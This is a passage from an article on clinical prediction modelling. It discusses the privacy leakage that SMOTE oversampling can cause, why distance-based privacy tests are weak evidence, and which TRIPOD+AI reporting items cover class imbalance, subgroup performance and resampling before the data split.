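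A hospital that shares only the trained model also takes some privacy risk. Ganev and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell from a classifier's predictions that a particular person was in its training data. The attack's average ROC AUC was 0.58 for classifiers trained on real data and 0.68 for those trained after SMOTE. None of the 34 privacy records in the PubMed search compared attacks with and without oversampling, so this evidence comes from one set of experiments on benchmark data.

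SMOTE can be a misleading baseline for privacy too. Several studies of diffusion models describe the synthetic records as privacy-preserving because they lie further from real records than SMOTE's do, a comparison similar to the one in the CA-GAN study. Ganev and colleagues found that a test based on such distances mostly missed the leakage from SMOTE. A greater distance than SMOTE's is therefore weak evidence of privacy, because SMOTE exposes real people and distance measures often miss that exposure.

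### What the TRIPOD+AI guideline asks

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out, in a 27-item checklist, what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model. The team developed the checklist through two rounds of surveys and a consensus meeting. It does not cover how to build a model.

Under item 13, researchers should state why and how they used any method for class imbalance, and describe any later recalibration. Only two of the 110 applications in the audit assessed calibration. Under item 15, researchers should explain how they chose any classification threshold. Under item 21, they should report the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis, which would reveal that a training set contained 7,200 sick women when the hospital had only 50.

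The guideline fits outcome balancing better than group balancing. Its glossary defines class imbalance as unequal numbers of people with and without the outcome, so a researcher who ran SMOTE on sex could reasonably think item 13 didn't apply. Item 14 would still apply because it covers any approach to fairness and the reason for it, but it doesn't mention recalibration. Item 7 calls for reporting whether data preparation was similar across sociodemographic groups, and item 23a calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals in key subgroups. Confidence intervals are especially useful after oversampling because, without them, a handful of real women can look like thousands.

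No item directly covers whether resampling came before or after the split. According to the glossary, though, no participant should be in both the training and the evaluation data, and the evaluation data should represent the people the model is intended for. Copying women before the split breaks the first rule, and testing on resampled data breaks the second. The fifteen-item checklist by Intharah and colleagues is more explicit, requiring researchers to fit every learned step on the training data only and to include class weights or a moved threshold as a baseline, but it has no item on demographic groups.
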